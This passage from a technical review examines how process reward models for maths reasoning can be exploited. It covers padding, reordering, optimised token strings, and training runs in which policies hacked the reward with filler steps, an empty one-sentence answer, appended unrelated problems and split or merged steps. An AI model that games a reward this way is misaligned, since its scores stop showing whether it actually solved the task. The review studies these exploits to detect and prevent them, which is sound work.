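An earlier study supports part of the Skywork column. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tried the three question edits on Skywork's smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. They sampled 32 solutions to each question and measured how far the score moved in either direction. Deleting the question moved the score least, pairing the solution with another question moved it moderately, and changing the numbers moved it most, especially on GSM8K.

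Xu and colleagues also had this PRM pick the best of 16 answers without giving it the question. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.1%, compared with 66.5% when the PRM was given the question and 64.4% when the policy answered without a PRM. Most of the benefit from ranking therefore remained without the question.

These three edits point to a possible exploit, though they aren't exploits themselves because a policy can't edit the question. If a PRM's score depends mainly on whether the solution is internally consistent, a policy could score well by solving an easier problem than the one it was given.

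### Edits that leave correctness unchanged

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, focused on edits that change neither the final answer nor its correctness. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench. In half of the solutions, the same model inserted an error near the middle and carried it through to a wrong answer. After discarding unusable solutions, they had 4,687.

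The three edits are easiest to see on their short example solution. Step 1 computes $a = 2 \cdot 3 = 6$, step 2 independently computes $b = 5 - 1 = 4$, and step 3 adds $a$ and $b$ to get 10.

- Step inflation adds restatements, such as a remark after step 1 that $a$ is now defined.
- Reordering swaps steps 1 and 2, which is harmless because neither uses the other's result.
- Confidence injection puts "Clearly" or "By definition" in front of the steps.

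None of these makes the solution any more or less correct, so a change in its score has no justification. Shihab and colleagues measure two kinds of damage. The score-inflation rate is the share of traces whose score $S$ rises by more than 10% under an edit $\mathcal{A}$:

$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{S(\mathcal{A}(x_j)) > 1.1\, S(x_j)\}$$

The correlation loss compares how well scores track correctness $Y$ before and after the edit:

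$$\Delta\rho = \rho(S(X), Y) - \rho(S(\mathcal{A}(X)), Y)$$

An edit can inflate scores without weakening their correlation with correctness, and vice versa. Suppose two correct traces score 0.8 and 0.7, and two wrong ones score 0.4 and 0.3. If an edit adds 0.1 to every score, the inflation rate is 100%, but the correlation with correctness stays at 0.97. If the edit instead swaps the 0.7 and the 0.4, the average score stays the same and only one trace in four is inflated, but the correlation drops to 0.24.

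The distinction between inflated scores and a loss of correlation matters for training with GRPO, which compares each answer only with others to the same problem. Inflated scores initially reward a policy for adding padding, because a padded answer beats an unpadded one of the same quality. Once every answer contains the padding, a uniform rise in scores cancels out, but a loss of correlation doesn't, because the scores have become a worse guide to which answer is right.

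| PRM | Correlation before | Loss, added steps | Loss, reordering | Inflation rate, added steps | Inflation rate, reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

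The PRMs have different weak points. Added steps raise the scores of nearly half of all traces with Qwen's PRM, while Math-Shepherd and Skywork's PRM are more sensitive to the order of the steps. Confidence phrases have less effect, lowering no model's correlation by more than 0.020, though they raise the scores of 13.9% of traces with Qwen's PRM. RLHFlow's PRM looks the most robust, but its scores hardly tracked correctness to begin with, so the correlation could not fall much.

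The inflation rate depends partly on how high a PRM's scores start, which affects these comparisons. Scores can't exceed 1, so a trace that starts above 0.91 can't rise by 10% and never counts toward the rate. A PRM that gives most traces very high scores will therefore have a low inflation rate, even if an edit easily raises the scores of the rest.

The reordering results need the most caution because reordering doesn't always preserve the reasoning. Three annotators checked 500 edited traces and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with added steps and 1.1% of those with confidence phrases. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid edits they found, but no one checked most of the traces. A PRM should give a lower score to a trace that uses a quantity before defining it, so some of the correlation loss may reflect correct scoring. The inflation rate is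 safer evidence, since an invalid reordering shouldn't raise a score.

Shihab and colleagues explain the correlation loss under reordering as noise. If an edit adds random variation with standard deviation $\sigma_\eta$, unrelated to correctness or to the original score, then the correlation shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}}$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the original scores. For Math-Shepherd's correlation to fall from 0.381 to 0.229 in this way, the noise would have to vary about 1.3 times as much as the scores themselves. Their own plot of the scores suggests a different explanation. After reordering, the scores of the corrupted traces drift upwards while those of the correct traces mostly stay where they were. A shift that depends on correctness isn't noise in the sense of the formula. It is also worse news for training, because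 the wrong traces are the ones that gain.

Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores for every PRM in the table, although Zhang and colleagues found that the best rule for combining scores depends on how the PRM's training steps were labelled. The 47.6% is therefore a result for Qwen's PRM with averaged scores, and many developers would use that PRM with a different rule. The Skywork row is less certain than the others because Shihab and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, while Skywork's open PRMs have 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

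### The arithmetic of padding

The effect of added steps on a mean takes only a few lines to derive, and both Shihab and colleagues and Shihab and Afrin prove it. Take a trace of $k$ steps whose scores have mean $\bar r$, and append $m$ steps whose scores have mean $\bar u$. The original steps keep their scores, because a step's score depends only on the text up to that step. The scores now add up to $k\bar r + m\bar u$ over $k+m$ steps, so the mean changes by

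$$\frac{k\bar r + m\bar u}{k+m} - \bar r = \frac{k\bar r + m\bar u - k\bar r - m\bar r}{k+m} = \frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r)$$

Padding raises the mean exactly when the added steps score better than the original average. Suppose the five steps of a trace score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, for a mean of 0.600. Five added steps at 0.95 change the mean by

$$\frac{5}{10}\,(0.95 - 0.600) = 0.175$$

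which brings it to 0.775. One added step would give 0.658 and fifteen would give 0.863, and no amount of padding can take it past 0.95. The minimum stays at 0.2 throughout, because appending steps can't remove the worst one. Under the last-step rule, by contrast, a single added step would lift the score from 0.2 to 0.95.

The formula explains two of the findings in *EST-PRM*. Added steps lowered Math-Shepherd's average score by only 0.027, as happens when restatements score a little below the surrounding steps. Padding also did more damage on GSM8K than on the other problem sets, because GSM8K solutions are shorter, so $k$ is smaller and each added step carries more weight. But the formula is only approximate for *EST-PRM*, because its restatements sit in the middle of the trace and can change the scores of later steps.

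It also explains why the two sets of fixed edits seem to conflict. In PRM-BiasBench, making a trace wordier slightly lowered its score with Qwen's PRM, whereas in EST-PRM, adding steps often raised it. PRM-BiasBench lengthened the text inside existing steps and took the minimum step score, so it added no new high scores that could raise an average. A tester who concludes from PRM-BiasBench that length doesn't matter would miss the padding exploit.

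### Searching for edits that flip the answer

Fixed edits show that a score can move when it shouldn't. For training, the more worrying case is an edit that makes a trace worse and raises its score at the same time. Shihab and Afrin searched for these. They define the exploit gain of an edit $\tau$ on a trace $x$ as

$$\ell(x, \tau) = \mathbf{1}\{x \text{ is correct and } \tau(x) \text{ is wrong}\} \times \max(0,\; S(\tau(x)) - S(x))$$

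A simple answer check determines whether the answer has changed from right to wrong, so the finding doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning.

The search covers five types of edit in five sizes, which form a grid of 25 cells. The edits add a confident but unjustified conclusion, add fluent sentences that only appear to check the work, present the wrong answer in authoritative mathematical language, replace the final number with a nearby one, or repeat the wrong answer several times. A method called MAP-Elites keeps the best edit found so far in each cell. In each round it picks one of these edits, changes its type or size, and keeps the new version if it does better than the edit already in its cell. The grid shows how many different tricks work, whereas an ordinary search for the single best edit tends to return many variants of one trick.

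The search tested 4,815 edited versions of 107 correct GSM8K solutions on Qwen's PRM, with the mean as the aggregation rule, and found 44 exploits. They raised the score by 0.087 on average and by 0.294 at most. The search found at least one exploit for 16.8% of the problems (95% interval: 10.3% to 24.3%). The exploits filled ten of the 25 cells, so at least two of the five types of edit worked. A rerun on MATH-500 gave broadly similar results with the mean.

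The padding formula needs one more term to describe these exploits, because the wrong answer itself costs something. If changing the answer lowers the scores of the original steps by $d$ in total, the mean changes by

$$\frac{m(\bar u - \bar r) - d}{k+m}$$

and the exploit succeeds only if $m(\bar u - \bar r) > d$. Suppose the wrong answer costs 0.6 and padding scores 0.99. A trace with a mean of 0.90 then needs seven added steps before the wrong version comes out ahead. At a mean of 0.60 it needs two.

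This may be why the search succeeded on only one problem in six. It started from correct solutions to easy problems, which a good PRM already scores close to 1, so padding could add little. A policy in training also writes many flawed traces with low average scores, which the same padding could raise much more. The maximum gain of 0.294 is therefore a poor guide to how much a policy could increase its reward by padding flawed traces.

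The formula also explains why only the mechanical edits that added filler produced exploits in Shihab and Afrin's control experiment. The other edits added no high-scoring steps to offset the penalty for the wrong answer.

In a control in *EST-PRM*, neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, about a tenth of the loss from restatements. This seems at odds with the result above, but the two controls measure different things on different models. Filler can raise the scores of right and wrong traces together, leaving the correlation unchanged, and still give a padded wrong answer a higher score than the correct one it replaced.

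RLHFlow's PRM had 645 exploits under the mean, but none raised the score by more than 0.005. That is about 15 times as many exploits as Qwen's PRM had, but the gains were nearly 60 times smaller, and for most purposes size matters more than count. The gains may be tiny because the PRM scores padding and ordinary steps almost alike, which makes $\bar u - \bar r$ close to zero. This would also fit its weak correlation with correctness in *EST-PRM*. Although a PRM whose scores barely respond to the text is hard to exploit, a policy can't learn much from it.

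Shihab and Afrin also scored each PRM's exploits with the other PRM. All the exploits found on Qwen's PRM raised the RLHFlow score, and 93% of those found on RLHFlow's raised the Qwen score. The 93% is puzzling because, if it applies to all 645 RLHFlow exploits, about 600 of them work on Qwen's PRM, yet the search on that PRM found only 44 with the same grid and budget. Until someone explains the difference, these transfer rates are weak evidence that exploits carry over from one PRM to another.

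The search was a weaker test of the PRM than its name suggests. The budget of 45 edits per trace exceeds the number of cells, each a combination of edit type and size, so a tester could try every combination. Exhaustive and random search each filled 12 cells, while MAP-Elites filled 10 and a search for only the single best edit filled 3. The exploits come from the tester's list of edit types, so even a full grid can't put an upper limit on the damage from edits outside the grid.

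### Optimised token strings

Tiwari and colleagues dropped the requirement that the text make sense. They took eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems and looked for one string of tokens that would raise the PRM's score when added to any of them. Tokens are discrete, so the score has no gradient with respect to them. They used the usual workaround, which is to replace each token with a weighted mixture of all possible tokens, adjust the weights by gradient ascent and gradually force each mixture towards a single token. After 1,000 iterations, they tested the string on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which they had not used in the optimisation.

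| PRM | String length | Score on the AIME 2024 traces | Score on the held-out traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 50 tokens | 0.237 → 0.576 | 0.305 → 0.529 |
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 100 tokens | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 100 tokens | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 100 tokens | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

With the smaller Skywork PRM, a single 100-token string raises the score of flawed solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The string also works on problems that weren't used to find it, so it doesn't depend on the details of any one solution. Eight traces per set is a very small sample, but an increase of 0.619 is too large to be due to chance. The changes for the two larger PRMs, +0.058 and −0.042, could both be due to chance in a sample this small. All the problems also come from the same competition.

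The result for Qwen's PRM counts as INCONCLUSIVE, even though it looks like robustness, because the standard for closed-loop probes requires the proxy to rise for a PASS. The optimiser failed even on its own eight traces. Their score fell from 0.658 to 0.437, so the best string it found was worse than no string.

Two features of the set-up may explain the failure. First, the score was the minimum over the steps, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that raising one step's score lowered others. Second, they placed the string between the question and the solution for this PRM, where it can disturb the score of every later step. For Skywork's PRMs, they put the string at the end and counted only the last step's score, which is the easiest target. The comparison between Qwen and Skywork therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of the aggregation rule and the string's position.

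Tiwari and colleagues also measured the volume under the reward surface around each optimised string, because an exploit is easier to find by chance if nearby strings score well too. For the smaller Skywork PRM, this volume was 2.2 times that around a random 100-token string. Qwen's PRM had the largest volume in the study, but its string didn't work on the held-out traces, so volume is evidently a poor predictor of whether an exploit will transfer.

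### From a static exploit to a trained policy

An optimised string proves that a PRM can give a high score to text with no reasoning behind it. This matters if someone with access to the PRM's weights can submit text to be ranked. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen in training, because a policy learns only from text it writes itself. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) note in *AdvJudge-Zero* that strings from gradient-based attacks are so improbable under a language model that a real policy would never sample them.

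Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this point into a prediction. They studied language-model judges that accept or reject a final answer and that sometimes accept junk, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each type of junk they multiplied two rates, both measured before training:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

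Here $N$ is the number of responses per update, $\hat p$ is how often the starting policy produces the junk, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. A static probe on its own measures only FPR. In the 12 main runs where a policy exploited its judge, the type of junk it exploited first always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest FPR in only six.

Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per update. At that rate, a hypothetical string that always fools the verifier but appears in only one in a billion responses would turn up about once in four million updates. By contrast, if 5% of responses contained padding and a fifth of those earned an undeserved reward, the policy would receive two or three such rewards per update.

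The evidence for this rule is limited, because Lyu and colleagues tested judges, not PRMs, and trained only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from that policy matched any of the 14 types of junk, so they had to plant junk in its fine-tuning data. In control runs without planting, the policy did not exploit even the most vulnerable judge in 300 updates. A PRM's graded score also complicates the calculation, since a small undeserved gain can still matter if it puts a trace ahead of others in its group. But the logic still applies to PRMs, because no reward can reinforce a trace that the policy never writes.

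The padding exploits are a more serious warning for training than the token string, even though their largest gain is less than half as big. Language models already restate results and announce that they are checking their work in ordinary solutions, so a policy would be rewarded for such steps from the start of training. A tester can estimate how often a policy does this, without any training, by counting these steps in the starting policy's traces.

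Static probes can also miss exploits that a policy would find. PRM-BiasBench, *EST-PRM* and the grid search all start from complete solutions, and most of their edits reword, rearrange or lengthen them. None tests a trace that makes no mathematical claims. A PRM that looks for errors might well give such a trace a high score, since there are no errors in it.

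## What happens when a policy is trained on the verifier's scores?

A static probe can only score traces that the tester supplies or that a search over the tester's edits can reach. In a closed-loop probe, the traces come from a policy in training, so they can contain exploits that nobody thought to look for. The procedure has four steps:

1. The tester freezes the PRM. If its weights changed during the run, a rising score could come from the PRM as well as from the policy.
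2. The policy trains on the PRM's scores until the stopping rule ends the run.
3. At regular checkpoints, the tester saves the policy, has it solve held-out problems, and records the proxy and reference rewards on the same traces. The log also includes the length of the traces, the number of steps and the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output has moved from that of the starting policy.
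4. If the two rewards diverge, the tester reads the outputs, beginning with wrong answers that score highly. The curves show when an exploit appeared, but only the text shows what it is.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, draws on an idealised analysis of GRPO to argue that training amplifies whatever a verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

### Filler steps under a summed reward

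Gao and colleagues documented reward hacking in October 2024. They used PPO to train a policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on two rewards. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its PRM score, between 0 and 1. The PRM started from the same base model as the policy and was trained on Math-Shepherd-style labels. The answer reward should have made hacking harder than in a run on PRM scores alone.

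The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set. Greedy decoding picks the policy's most likely next token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Answer check alone | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Answer check plus PRM, after 1 epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| The same with normalised PRM scores, after 2 epochs | 29.7% | 27.1% |
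| The same with normalised PRM scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |

Adding the PRM's scores to the reward cut greedy accuracy to less than half its value before training. Sampled accuracy fell by only two points, so a tester who logged only that could have mistaken the drop for noise. The policy trained on normalised scores seemed almost unharmed after two epochs but had collapsed by the fifth.

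One output, a reply to a question asking for the tenth term of a number sequence, shows the kind of steps the policy had learned to repeat. It opens with steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Establish formula" (0.96), which name a task without carrying it out. It then continues with steps that are only a single word or an emoji, and its total return is 146.42.

The late filler steps score only 0.12 to 0.20, so the PRM rated them as poor. But the step scores are summed, so any step with a positive score raises the total. At 0.13 to 0.20 a step, between 25 and 40 filler steps add as much to the total as a correct answer. The PRM would have received a PASS on a static test of whether it ranks filler below real work.

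Gao and colleagues confirmed the explanation by adding nonsense steps to the end of correct solutions or repeating a step from the middle. These changes raised the total PRM reward far above that of the original solution. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step didn't solve the problem, and neither did dividing the total by length, which could still favour a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough.

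They proposed two changes that limit the total. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step score and replaces any positive result with zero, so an extra step can never raise the total. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step, and gives the last step no PRM reward. For a trace of $K$ steps, everything but the first score then cancels:

$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1$$

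With both changes, greedy accuracy on MATH reached 31.4%, 0.9 points higher than with the answer check alone. The changes helped on MATH mainly by stopping the PRM from making results worse. On GSM8K, training raised the same policy's accuracy from 50.2% to 68.8%, though the answer check also contributed to that rise.

### A policy that stops doing mathematics

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a PRM's scores as the reward, with no answer check. They also tracked accuracy during training. They did this once with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, using the last step's score, and once with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, using the lowest step score.

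With Skywork's PRM, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. Accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems in a year's AIME.

With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The static probes left out this kind of trace. It makes no mathematical claim, so the PRM finds no error.

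The minimum was only partly responsible for the collapse. When a trace has only one step, the minimum, mean, product and last-step rules all give the same score, so none of them would have penalised the empty sentence. A sum would have favoured longer traces, but it would also have encouraged the filler that ruined the earlier runs. GRPO also makes such a collapse hard to reverse, because once every trace in a group is the same sentence, all the advantages are zero and the scores no longer change the policy.

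### The rephrasing test

In the Skywork run, the rising score could have reflected better reasoning that still didn't reach the right answer. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by rewording the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it hadn't trained on, without changing the mathematics. If the gain came from reasoning, the reworded solutions should score as well as the originals.

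| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Training raised the score by 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395. Rewording removed 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169 of that, so the share of the gain that depended on style is

$$\frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The test lacks a control in which the starting policy's solutions are also reworded. Rewording lowered scores by an average of 0.02 in PRM-BiasBench, though that was with Skywork's larger PRM and different traces. If the same loss applied here, the share of the gain due to wording would be about 38%. This correction is small, so wording still seems to account for a good part of the gain.

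Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% the content component, but a solution can keep its score after rewording even if its reasoning is wrong. Rewording keeps the number of steps, their order and any false claims, and a PRM might overrate all of these. Accuracy on the training problems never passed 4%, so few of the high scores there can have gone to correct solutions. The 43% is therefore better read as the share of the gain that depends on phrasing, and the share due to hacking could be much larger.

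### Whether the policy had room to improve

AIME is very hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so accuracy might have stayed flat under any reward. Tiwari and colleagues report no control run that used the answer check as the reward. *VeriGate* trained the same starting policy with GRPO on the answers to MATH problems, and the resulting model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems. The training problems were different, so this isn't an exact control, but it suggests that accuracy would have stayed low in the Skywork run even with a perfect reward.

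The objection is weaker for the empty sentence. The sentence obviously solves nothing, so we don't need an accuracy curve to know that a score of 1.0 is wrong. For Skywork, the argument depends more on accuracy, so it needs evidence from problems that the policy can solve.

*VeriGate* provides such problems for Qwen's PRM. It compared training the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the answer check with training it on the product of the PRM's step scores.

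| Test set | Trained on the answer check | Trained on the PRM's scores |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.1% | 31.2% |
| MATH-500 | 39.8% | 14.2% |
| AMC | 15.1% | 3.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 15.3% | 5.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on the PRM's scores did far worse on every test set where the policy had room to improve. Results on AIME alone would have shown no difference between a good reward and a harmful one.

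With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the harm almost vanished: 92.0% against 92.3% on GSM8K, and 61.0% against 61.7% on MATH-500. This does not show that larger policies are safe. The 7-billion runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, with the same learning rate as the full training of the smaller model. The two rewards may have given similar results because neither changed the policy much. Without evidence that the PRM's score rose substantially, the 7-billion run counts as INCONCLUSIVE.

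*VeriGate* also reports a case in which diverging curves made training look worse than it was. It collected 2,969 MATH problems on which every attempt still failed after one epoch of ordinary training, then trained a policy on those problems alone. The PRM's score rose quickly while accuracy on them stayed near zero, which looks like reward hacking. Yet this policy scored 64.5% on GSM8K, compared with 49.4% for a policy trained on the same problems with the answer check. The comparison favors the PRM, since an answer check provides almost no training signal when every answer is wrong. Even so, when the reference reward stays at zero, a tester needs easier held-out problems to distinguish hacking from progress too small to produce correct answers.

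A second PRM can serve as an extra check. On the hard problems, Qwen's PRM gave the policy trained on its scores an average of 0.51, while Math-Shepherd gave it 0.03. Only 1.7% of the policy's answers were correct, so Math-Shepherd's score was about right as a prediction of success. But its score was far too high for the policy trained with *VeriGate*'s own method, which uses the PRM only when every answer in a group fails. That policy scored 0.14 with 1.6% of its answers correct. *VeriGate* takes the 0.14 as a sign of better reasoning, though it could equally be Math-Shepherd's error. Disagreement between PRMs is a good reason to read the outputs, but a high score from the second PRM doesn't show that the outputs are sound.

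The wrong answers that Qwen's PRM scored highly had more words and more steps than those it scored low. The product of the step scores does not reward length itself. The paper's example, a tidy, wordy geometry solution with a basic error, suggests that the PRM overrated orderly presentation.

### One PRM with three policies

A single training run can't show how much the result depends on the policy. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used two PRMs to train three policies, repeating each run with three random seeds. They trained both PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the traces in PRM800K. The supervised PRM learned from the human step labels, while the unsupervised one learned instead from the probabilities that the base model assigned to each possible position of the first error.

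Training used the harder problems in MATH and lasted up to 532 updates. The reward was close to the minimum step score. These are the results when the PRM supplied the whole reward:

| Policy | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty or meaningless replies from about update 30 | Single-step replies from about update 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse before update 50 | No hacking observed |
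| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred updates | No hacking observed |

The unsupervised PRM would have received a FAIL with one policy and might have received a PASS with the other two. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on its scores gave higher MATH-500 accuracy than training on the answer check, 82.9% against 80.1%. The policies differ in size and in prior mathematical training, so the runs don't show which difference explains why only two of them finished.

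The single-step replies resemble the empty sentence but are less absurd. Given $|2n-7| = 3$ to solve, the policy correctly outputs that there are two cases to consider, then stops soon after. Stopping early is the safest way to get a high score, because the minimum over one correct step is as high as the minimum over ten correct steps, and each further step is another chance to make a mistake.

In the Qwen2.5-7B runs, the average reply suddenly became much shorter at the point of collapse, and the KL divergence from the starting policy jumped. Both are easy to log and need no reference answers. They can't replace the reference reward, because a policy that learned to solve problems more concisely would also write shorter replies, but testers can use them to decide which parts of a run to examine.

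Gadetsky and colleagues saved the policy every 50 updates, and some runs collapsed before the first save, leaving no usable policy to evaluate. In runs with a usable checkpoint, accuracy had often improved before the collapse. The smallest policy reached 74.7% on MATH-500 with the supervised PRM before it collapsed, compared with 70.0% with the answer check. If a probe had stopped at that point, the run would have looked like a success.

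### Exploits that follow from the reward formula

A reward can use a PRM's scores in many ways, and each formula creates its own incentives. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested several formulas with the same generative PRM, which ends its critique with a verdict on the whole solution. They first trained the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to mark where each step and the final answer begin and end, then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems.

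#### Appended problems

The simplest reward was the final verdict, $y = 1$ for a correct solution and $y = 0$ for a wrong one. The policy learned to attempt the problem, give an answer, and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case the problem is to find how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer is 204. The policy answers 2.5, which is a walking speed, then correctly multiplies a small matrix by −½, and the PRM gives the response the full score of 1.0.

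The formula can reward a response that solves a different problem from the one given, because the score is based on one verdict on the entire response and does not depend on which problem was solved. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell to nearly zero.

Rahman and colleagues then set the reward to zero unless the response contained exactly one final answer with nothing after it. The same PRM, which had failed completely as a reward without this rule, now produced a policy that averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% after training on the known answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Two of the six are AIME sets, where one problem moves the score by more than three points, but the PRM-trained policy also did better on all six when they averaged 16 attempts per problem. Random rewards left accuracy flat on the three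 benchmarks where they tried them, so the gain didn't come from training alone.

#### Split steps

Another formula added credit for the share of steps that the PRM marked correct. For a trace with $n$ steps, $k$ of them marked correct, the reward was

$$0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \cdot y$$

Suppose a wrong solution has five steps and the PRM approves three. Its reward is 0.4 × 3/5 = 0.24. If the policy adds 15 trivial steps that the PRM also approves, the reward rises to 0.4 × 18/20 = 0.36, though the answer is still wrong. When every answer in a group is wrong, this difference determines which traces the update favours. The share of correct steps is a mean, so the padding arithmetic from the static probes applies here too.

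The average number of steps rose with the reward during training. On a problem about number bases, the policy used 19 steps at update 80 and 39 at update 270, splitting simple rewriting into separate steps. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70, but only the longer one mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before ruling it out. This reward formula gave the lowest test accuracy of those compared.

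Step counts also grew under a formula called Selective Advantage, which reinforces a successful solution only on the steps marked correct and penalises a failed one only on the steps marked wrong. The PRM had trouble judging very long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong. According to Rahman and colleagues, most steps therefore kept their advantages, which cancelled the selection. Under their formula, that holds only for successful solutions. In a failed solution, the steps marked correct receive no penalty, so a long failed solution with few marked errors receives almost none. This gives the policy a stronger incentive to write long solutions than the paper's explanation does.

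#### Merged steps

A third type of reward, Global Step-Reward, had the opposite effect. Each correct step in a trace of $K$ steps earns $1/K$ and each wrong step earns $-1/K$. Otherwise the method works like step-level GRPO, in which each token's advantage includes the normalised rewards of its own step and all later steps.

Take a group of two solutions, both entirely correct, one written as a single step and the other as four. The step rewards are 1 for the single step and 0.25 for each of the four. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.3, so the single step gets

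$$\frac{1 - 0.4}{0.3} = +2$$

and each of the four gets

$$\frac{0.25 - 0.4}{0.3} = -0.5$$

The first step of the longer solution is assigned the sum of all four, which is −2. The update therefore favours the single-step solution, even though the two are equally good. In the full formula, this part makes up only 20% of the advantage and the verdict makes up the rest, but when the verdicts are equal, this part alone determines which solution the update favours.

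The policy ended up putting its whole solution into one step. The PRM still split that text into several parts when scoring it, but it usually approved the first part, which was enough to get the reward.

### Evidence beyond mathematics

All these training runs use mathematics problems. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, looked for the same incentives in VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 traces on 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test in subjects from law to biology. The researchers calculated which stored trace would earn the most reward for each question, but did not train a policy.

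In the dataset, each good line of reasoning has a label of +1 and each poor line −1, and a correct answer adds 1. One more good line therefore adds as much as a correct answer. A trace with ten good lines and a wrong answer scores 10, while a trace with five good lines and a correct answer scores 6.

About 52% of the traces have the correct answer, but most of these (44.8% of all traces) score below the best trace for their question. Only 10.6% of all traces get the top score for their question, and about three in ten of those (3.2% of all traces) have the wrong answer.

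The 44.8% overstates the danger because it also counts correct traces that score below a longer correct trace. A policy that learned from such a comparison would become wordier but no less accurate. The 3.2% comes closer to measuring harmful incentives.

Forbes and colleagues also applied Delta to these traces. The share of correct traces below the maximum fell to 0.6%, but the share of wrong traces at the maximum rose to 13.5%, and they conclude that Delta doesn't fully prevent hacking. Much of that 13.5% may not be hacking, though. Under Delta, a trace's score depends only on its answer and its first line's label, so a wrong trace can outscore a correct one only if the correct one's first line has a −1. Such correct traces would be among the 0.6%, which is too small a share to account for all the wrong traces at the maximum, given an average of 15 traces per question. The rest probably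 come from questions with no correct trace, where some wrong trace must have the highest score. Part of the 3.2% may also come from such questions.

The study therefore supports the claim that summing step labels can give a wrong trace a higher score than a correct one outside mathematics too. Whether a policy would learn to produce such traces in those subjects remains untested. The calculation also uses the dataset's labels, and a PRM trained on them would add its own errors.

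The following table covers only exploits that a policy reached in training.

| Exploit | Scoring feature behind it | Sign that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Short filler steps (Gao and colleagues) | The sum adds any positive step score | Step count and length rose while accuracy fell |
| Fluent but wrong solutions (Tiwari and colleagues, Skywork's PRM) | The last step's score depends partly on wording | Accuracy stayed flat, and rewording lowered the score |
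| One empty sentence (Tiwari and colleagues, Qwen's PRM) | A step without claims has no errors to mark down | Reward hit 1.0 with identical outputs and 0% accuracy |
| Orderly but wrong solutions (*VeriGate*) | The product is high if every step looks plausible | A second PRM gave far lower scores |
| Empty replies (Gadetsky and colleagues, supervised PRM) | The PRM gives high scores to text with no reasoning | Length dropped and KL divergence jumped |
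| Stopping after one step (Gadetsky and colleagues, unsupervised PRM) | A minimum gives no credit for finishing | Length dropped, and the outputs broke off early |
| An appended, solved problem (Rahman and colleagues) | One verdict covers the whole response | Reward hit 1.0 while test accuracy collapsed |
| Split steps (Rahman and colleagues) | The reward includes the share of correct steps | Step count rose together with the reward |
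| Merged steps (Rahman and colleagues) | Each step's reward is divided by the number of steps | Step count fell to one |

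## Can exploitability be predicted from the verifier's errors?

A closed-loop probe needs a training run for each combination of PRM, policy and reward formula. Auditing the verifier alone takes much less compute. The tester runs the verifier on a fixed set of texts of known quality and counts its mistakes, hoping to predict from them whether a policy would learn to exploit the verifier.

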